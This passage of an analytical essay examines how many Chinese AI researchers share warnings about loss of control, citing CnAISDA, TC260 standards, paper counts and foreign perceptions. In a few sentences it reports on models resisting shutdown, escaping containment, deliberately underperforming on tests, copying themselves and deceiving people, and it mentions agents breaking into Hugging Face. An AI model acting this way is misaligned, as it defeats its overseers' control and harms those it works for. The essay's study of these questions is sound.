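Nobody knows, because no survey has asked a random sample of AI researchers working in China. The answer also depends on which warning is meant. Most participants in Zeng's 2021 survey accepted that strong AI would pose an existential risk. Yao went much further at the World AI Conference in July 2024. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) recounts that he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said there was absolutely no question that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Someone could easily have answered yes in Zeng's survey and still think that Yao overstated the danger.

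Many other Chinese AI scientists probably agree with those who warn that superhuman AI would be dangerous, but probably far fewer agree that the problem is urgent. The claim about urgency is mostly a guess based on what Chinese researchers and companies do.

One foreign observer has a similar impression of the companies. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) describes them as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect AI to match people but haven't taken in the idea of artificial superintelligence. If so, warnings about superintelligence would seem remote to the engineers who might build it. But the same post reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". People who talk like this are at least close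 to the idea of superintelligence.

### An institute without a budget

The influence of the scientists who warn is easier to trace. Their main achievement is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries have set up since 2023.

Singer and colleagues describe how CnAISDA came about. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark brought up safety institutes. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become China's institute, and websites appeared that claimed to belong to one. In September, Zeng showed the United Nations a slide naming a national safety network. CnAISDA launched in February 2025, at an event alongside an AI summit in Paris.

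Singer and colleagues name four people who helped to build the association: Yao, Zeng, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now runs a security studies centre at Tsinghua. MIRI lists the first three among the association's leaders. Fu announced it in a newspaper article, although its website didn't mention her. All four are well connected. For example, Xi Jinping has publicly praised Yao's work, and Xue chaired a government advisory body that in 2021 called for AI to remain under human control at all times.

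CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government, whereas the British and American institutes test powerful models. Its website was only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

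Singer and colleagues believe the scientists' concern is sincere, but that the government probably backs them mostly to get a seat at international meetings. They say CnAISDA holds "a minority position" in Chinese AI policy, which remains focused on growth. They were describing policy, so the phrase isn't evidence that only a minority of Chinese researchers worry about catastrophe.

They suggested that the World AI Conference of July 2025 would be an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home. The result was mixed. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. The conference also released an action plan with detailed safety proposals, but it wasn't clear how anyone would carry them out. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published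 that October, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) still thought CnAISDA faced obstacles to turning its ambition into influence.

CnAISDA's members don't all share its founders' priorities. One member, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), is a state think tank. In a report on AI safety, CAICT accepted that AGI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Membership therefore shows little more than an institution's willingness to join the discussion.

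### Whose safety?

Zhou Bowen's influence is more practical. He chairs the AI safety group of TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity and AI standards. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists the priorities TC260 published four days later, which included services that imitate people, guardrails, personal data, agent safety and grading the security of applications. Of these, only agent safety has an obvious connection to loss of control. Most of Zhou's deputies come from computer security bodies, and one works at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

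The committee has since moved somewhat towards Zhou's concerns. Its 90-page report on agents mapped 11 threats and proposed eight new standards (Concordia AI, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). Its September framework covered reports of models that resist shutdown, break out of containment or deliberately do badly on tests (MIRI).

However, much of what Chinese officials call AI safety is unrelated to loss of control. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", and often covers the security of the Party. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample questions for testing models that one of the bodies behind a national standard helped to write. The questions test whether a model classifies advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, and a work of public art as possible extremism. Ten of the 17 companies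 that had signed China's voluntary safety commitments contributed to these standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that China's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms, not the risks of the most advanced models.

*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), an article from an American think tank, concludes that the people who worry about advanced AI have far less institutional authority than the security and industrial ministries. It says that developers usually worry more about breaking rules on politically sensitive content, which could damage their business immediately. This seems right, because a company may never suffer for neglecting alignment but could quickly get into trouble if its chatbot insulted the Party.

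Even so, the warning scientists' language has reached *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. On November 16, 2026, it published an article saying that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for a slowdown, and some may read it as the journal's opinion rather than a change in policy.

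The scientists who warn seem to have had some effect on what officials say and rather less on what they require. Yao and Zeng said such things years earlier, but officials may have seen the danger for themselves after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The government also chooses which scientists to promote, partly because they are useful abroad. In July, one DigiChina contributor thought it was still unclear whether Xi's speech would lead to more technical safety research or just to tighter regulation.

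### What Chinese researchers work on

Chinese researchers who spend much of their time on a problem presumably think it matters, or at least that they can get funding for it. Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, counts Chinese papers on "frontier" safety, meaning the safety of the most advanced AI. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 such papers a month and 11 key research groups. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives newer figures from Concordia AI's July report: 57 papers a month by April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, and 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities.

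That is rapid growth from a very low base. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counted AI safety papers and all AI papers for 2019 to 2024. The table combines figures from ETO's *AI safety* page with its figures for AI as a whole, and the last column shows safety papers as a share of all AI papers.

| Where at least one author works | AI papers | Safety papers | Safety share |
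|---|---|---|---|
| China | 459,932 | 6,772 | 1.5% |
| United States | 261,681 | 11,829 | 4.5% |
| Tsinghua University | 14,290 | 588 | 4.1% |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 25,877 | 494 | 1.9% |
| Tencent | 3,410 | 162 | 4.8% |
| Alibaba | 3,663 | 125 | 3.4% |
| Microsoft | 4,641 | 326 | 7.0% |
| Meta | 1,746 | 124 | 7.1% |

Safety therefore makes up about three times as large a share of AI research in America as in China. The gap is narrowing. The number of Chinese safety papers grew by 365 percent over the period, while the number of all Chinese AI papers grew by 119 percent, so safety's share of Chinese AI research roughly doubled.

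Tsinghua's safety share is nearly as high as America's and almost three times the Chinese average. Yao, Xue, Fu and Zhang Bo all work there, and it is the university foreigners are most likely to visit. Someone who got to know Chinese AI through Tsinghua would meet many more people working on safety than someone who picked Chinese laboratories at random.

These figures are rough. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a machine learning model picked out the safety papers using a very broad definition and sometimes got them wrong. ETO also counts only papers with an English title or abstract. It has had trouble obtaining Chinese-language publications and advises particular caution with figures about China (ETO). The true share could be higher if Chinese scholars write about AI risk mainly in Chinese, or lower if the missing papers are mostly about things like factory inspection.

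### How much of it is about loss of control?

Only a small part of the research deals with extinction or loss of control, though neither ETO's count nor Concordia AI's isolates that part. ETO's definition covers safety, security and related concerns, so a paper about protecting an image classifier from doctored pictures would presumably qualify. Concordia AI's category is much closer to the subject, but it also includes work on misuse in biology and chemistry, and on methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

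For a rough upper limit, suppose that all 57 of Concordia AI's papers for April 2026 were about loss of control and that every month had as many. That would make 684 papers a year. Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025) reports that China published 273,900 AI papers in 2024, which would put the share at 0.25 percent. ETO's narrower count averages about 77,000 a year and would put it at 0.9 percent. The years and methods don't match, so these shares are reliable only to an order of magnitude. But unless Concordia AI has missed many papers, fewer than one Chinese AI paper in a hundred is about losing control of AI.

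Chinese scientists have, however, tested language models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness", and have published work on AI deception. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* mentions a paper in which researchers tried to measure the risk of agents copying themselves. These are the behaviours that worry Yao, so he isn't alone in thinking they deserve scientific attention.

A paper count is still a poor measure of what people believe. Few physicists work on nuclear disarmament, but that doesn't mean few of them fear nuclear war. Researchers also have to study what somebody will fund. Nick Corvino, who co-wrote the student survey, argued in October 2026 that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs open to them. EconoTimes, which reports his argument, found no figures on how much these researchers receive. It reports that donors gave Chinese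 scientific research 14.6 billion yuan in 2023, and that foreign charities can't legally fund work in China unless they register an office there or go through a Chinese partner.

The main Chinese AI companies have money but seem to put few people on the problem. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate that each has only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. They say that project leaders want senior researchers to improve capabilities instead, and that companies consider slower development too expensive. CMLKevin and Sun run a safety community and were looking for donations, so they have a reason to emphasise the shortage, but they also teach employees of these companies and are in a reasonable position to guess.

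Companies also publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published results for 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021 (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). Only nine models had results available by the time of release. But the total averages about 95 models per company, so many were probably minor versions that nobody would test separately. Companies may also test without publishing the results, as DeepSeek reportedly does for severe risks (SCSP).

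A scientist's statements about the danger are not a good guide to what their own institution does about it. Huang Tiejun has called for people to invest as much in dealing with risks as they do in their enthusiasm for development. Yet according to Logogram, the Beijing Academy of AI, which he chairs, has not been a major source of safety research. Zhou Bowen issues much milder warnings, but his Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write about one in ten of the papers that Concordia AI counted. Logogram considers some of the laboratory's work among the best in China, but notes that much of SafeWork, a project Zhou has promoted, is about things like hallucinations and computing efficiency.

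### How foreigners meet Chinese scientists

People outside China mostly hear from Chinese scientists who were selected for a purpose. MIRI, for example, wants governments to agree on limits to AI, and its memo collects statements showing that China might be willing to. Zeng appears in four of the 13 entries in the October 2026 version. The only other experts it names are Yao, Xue and Xiao Qian, all from Tsinghua, and most of the remaining entries quote officials or government documents. It doesn't include Zhu Song-Chun, Robin Li or anyone else who says the danger is remote.

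This isn't dishonest, since a negotiator who wants to know whether China has anyone to talk to needs such a list. But the memo doesn't show how common these views are among Chinese researchers, because MIRI would have found the same quotations whether 5 percent or 95 percent of them agreed.

Senator Bernie Sanders had a similar purpose when he held a panel on Capitol Hill in April 2026. He invited Tegmark and the Canadian-based researcher David Krueger, along with Zeng and Xue, who joined at 7 a.m. Beijing time. According to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, which includes a transcript, the panel argued that countries shouldn't treat AI as just another field of US-China competition.

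The transcript also shows how a host can make a guest's opinion sound simpler than it is. Sanders asked Zeng whether the uncontrolled development of AI seriously threatened humanity. Zeng agreed, but spent much of his answer on a different danger. He said companies want people to believe today's AI truly understands them, and that this mistaken belief could cause a catastrophe even without superintelligence. Sanders then offered the "bottom line" that AI could escape human control with calamitous results, and Zeng accepted it.

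Later Zeng disagreed with Krueger's bleak view of the future. He thought that a superintelligence might be "super altruistic", and that people should treat animals better so that AI could learn from their example. He said he wasn't against powerful AI, only its current design. Xue talked mostly about governance. He called international efforts fragmented, blaming geopolitics, the speed of the technology and uncertainty about the risks, and he denied that America and China were in a race. Describing the two only as Chinese experts warning of doom would leave out most of what they said here.

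The reaction in America was hostile. Fox News reported criticism of Sanders for "cozying up" to Chinese AI officials, and the Washington Post called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. A Chinese researcher who saw that coverage might reasonably decline the next invitation, and the small group who do accept would then appear even more often.

Concordia AI also strongly shapes what foreigners know. It counts the papers and writes the newsletters that many outsiders rely on. One of its analysts, Kwan Yee Ng, helped to write the International AI Safety Report of 2025 and speaks to foreign reporters. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Concordia AI staff briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco in October 2026. The group seems to compile its figures carefully, and they show how small the field is. But Concordia AI exists to promote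 AI safety, so the Chinese researchers it introduces to foreigners will mostly be those who care about safety too.

### What people hear inside China

Optimistic views about AI are often more likely to be heard inside China, since executives and state newspapers have good reasons to support the AI+ campaign. Even Chen Yixin, the security minister who wrote about AI's dangers in September, proposed tighter political control and stronger domestic technology instead of slower development.

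But Chinese media do cover the fears. In July 2026 the state broadcaster reported on a safety forum in Shanghai where one of the three main themes was agents escaping control and how to respond to such an emergency (CCTV's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布*, 2026). The report was short and respectful, with no sign that the subject was taboo. The forum was Concordia AI's own, according to its *AI Safety in China*, and Zhou and Xue were among the featured speakers. So the Chinese public, too, hears about loss of control largely from the same few people.

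Logogram thinks scientists like Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo are among the most prominent and authoritative voices on what AI will do to society for ordinary Chinese people with a moderate interest in AI. If so, they may influence public opinion whether or not their colleagues agree.

Those colleagues rarely speak publicly. Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek is an exception, and his post became famous partly because it was so unusual. Even he cut short his remarks about communism, joking (in Irene Zhang's translation) that he was worried about getting past the censors. Political limits are one reason to read every public statement from China carefully.

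Prominent sceptics are no more typical of the wider community than the scientists who warn. An engineer who thinks the danger is real but is too busy with work to say so publicly would not appear on either side of the debate.

### The opposite mistake

Logogram calls it "quite silly" to assume, as many foreigners do, that China has no debate about AI risk, and blames the assumption on people who can't read Chinese. It points out that Chinese researchers have read the same science fiction as everyone else, and that many younger ones follow the arguments on foreign social media. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a Carnegie Council podcast with Ng and her colleague Brian Tse, introduced the subject by saying that AI safety was much more advanced in China than people generally realized.

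A related belief is that the Chinese don't take AGI seriously. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, notes that several experts long insisted that China wasn't "AGI-pilled". He also describes a common American argument that the US can't slow down because China won't. Thompson had often heard intelligent people in the AI industry defend American strategy this way just after admitting that they weren't experts on China.

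It is a mistake to treat Yao as typical, which suits campaigners for a treaty, or as an outlier, which suits companies that want to go faster. The two views also draw on different evidence. Joint statements by scientists contain a lot of concern, while China's industrial policy contains hardly any, and neither source shows what the average researcher thinks.

### Is China unusual?

Western countries also have famous scientists who warn of catastrophe, while most AI researchers there work on other things. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are no more typical of AI researchers than Yao is. Few of the researchers in the University College London survey named existential risk as their greatest worry, and ETO found that safety made up about 2 percent of AI research worldwide. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported in 2024 that Google and Microsoft were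 among the largest contributors to safety research. So a gap between Yao and the average Chinese researcher wouldn't be evidence that Chinese researchers worry less than Western ones.

The gap could still be wider in China. The difference in published research, 1.5 percent against 4.5 percent, is too large to ignore despite the problems in the data. An older study by CSET, the Georgetown centre behind ETO, found a similar pattern in the most prominent papers. American work was unusually concentrated in new deep learning methods and in ethics and safety, and Chinese work in computer vision, surveillance and industry. These differences may reflect what governments and companies fund more than what scientists fear.

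America and China differ more clearly in where the warnings come from. In America they come from people inside the leading companies as well as from universities. Dario Amodei and Evan Hubinger work at Anthropic, as Jacob Coxon did until he resigned. China's best-known warnings come from professors and the heads of state-backed institutes. People at Chinese companies have raised the subject, as Lin Junyang did when he worried about a model throwing a bomb, but none has become known for it as Coxon did within a week. If engineers at DeepSeek or Moonshot have similar fears about their own models, foreigners would be unlikely to hear about them, and other people in China might be too.
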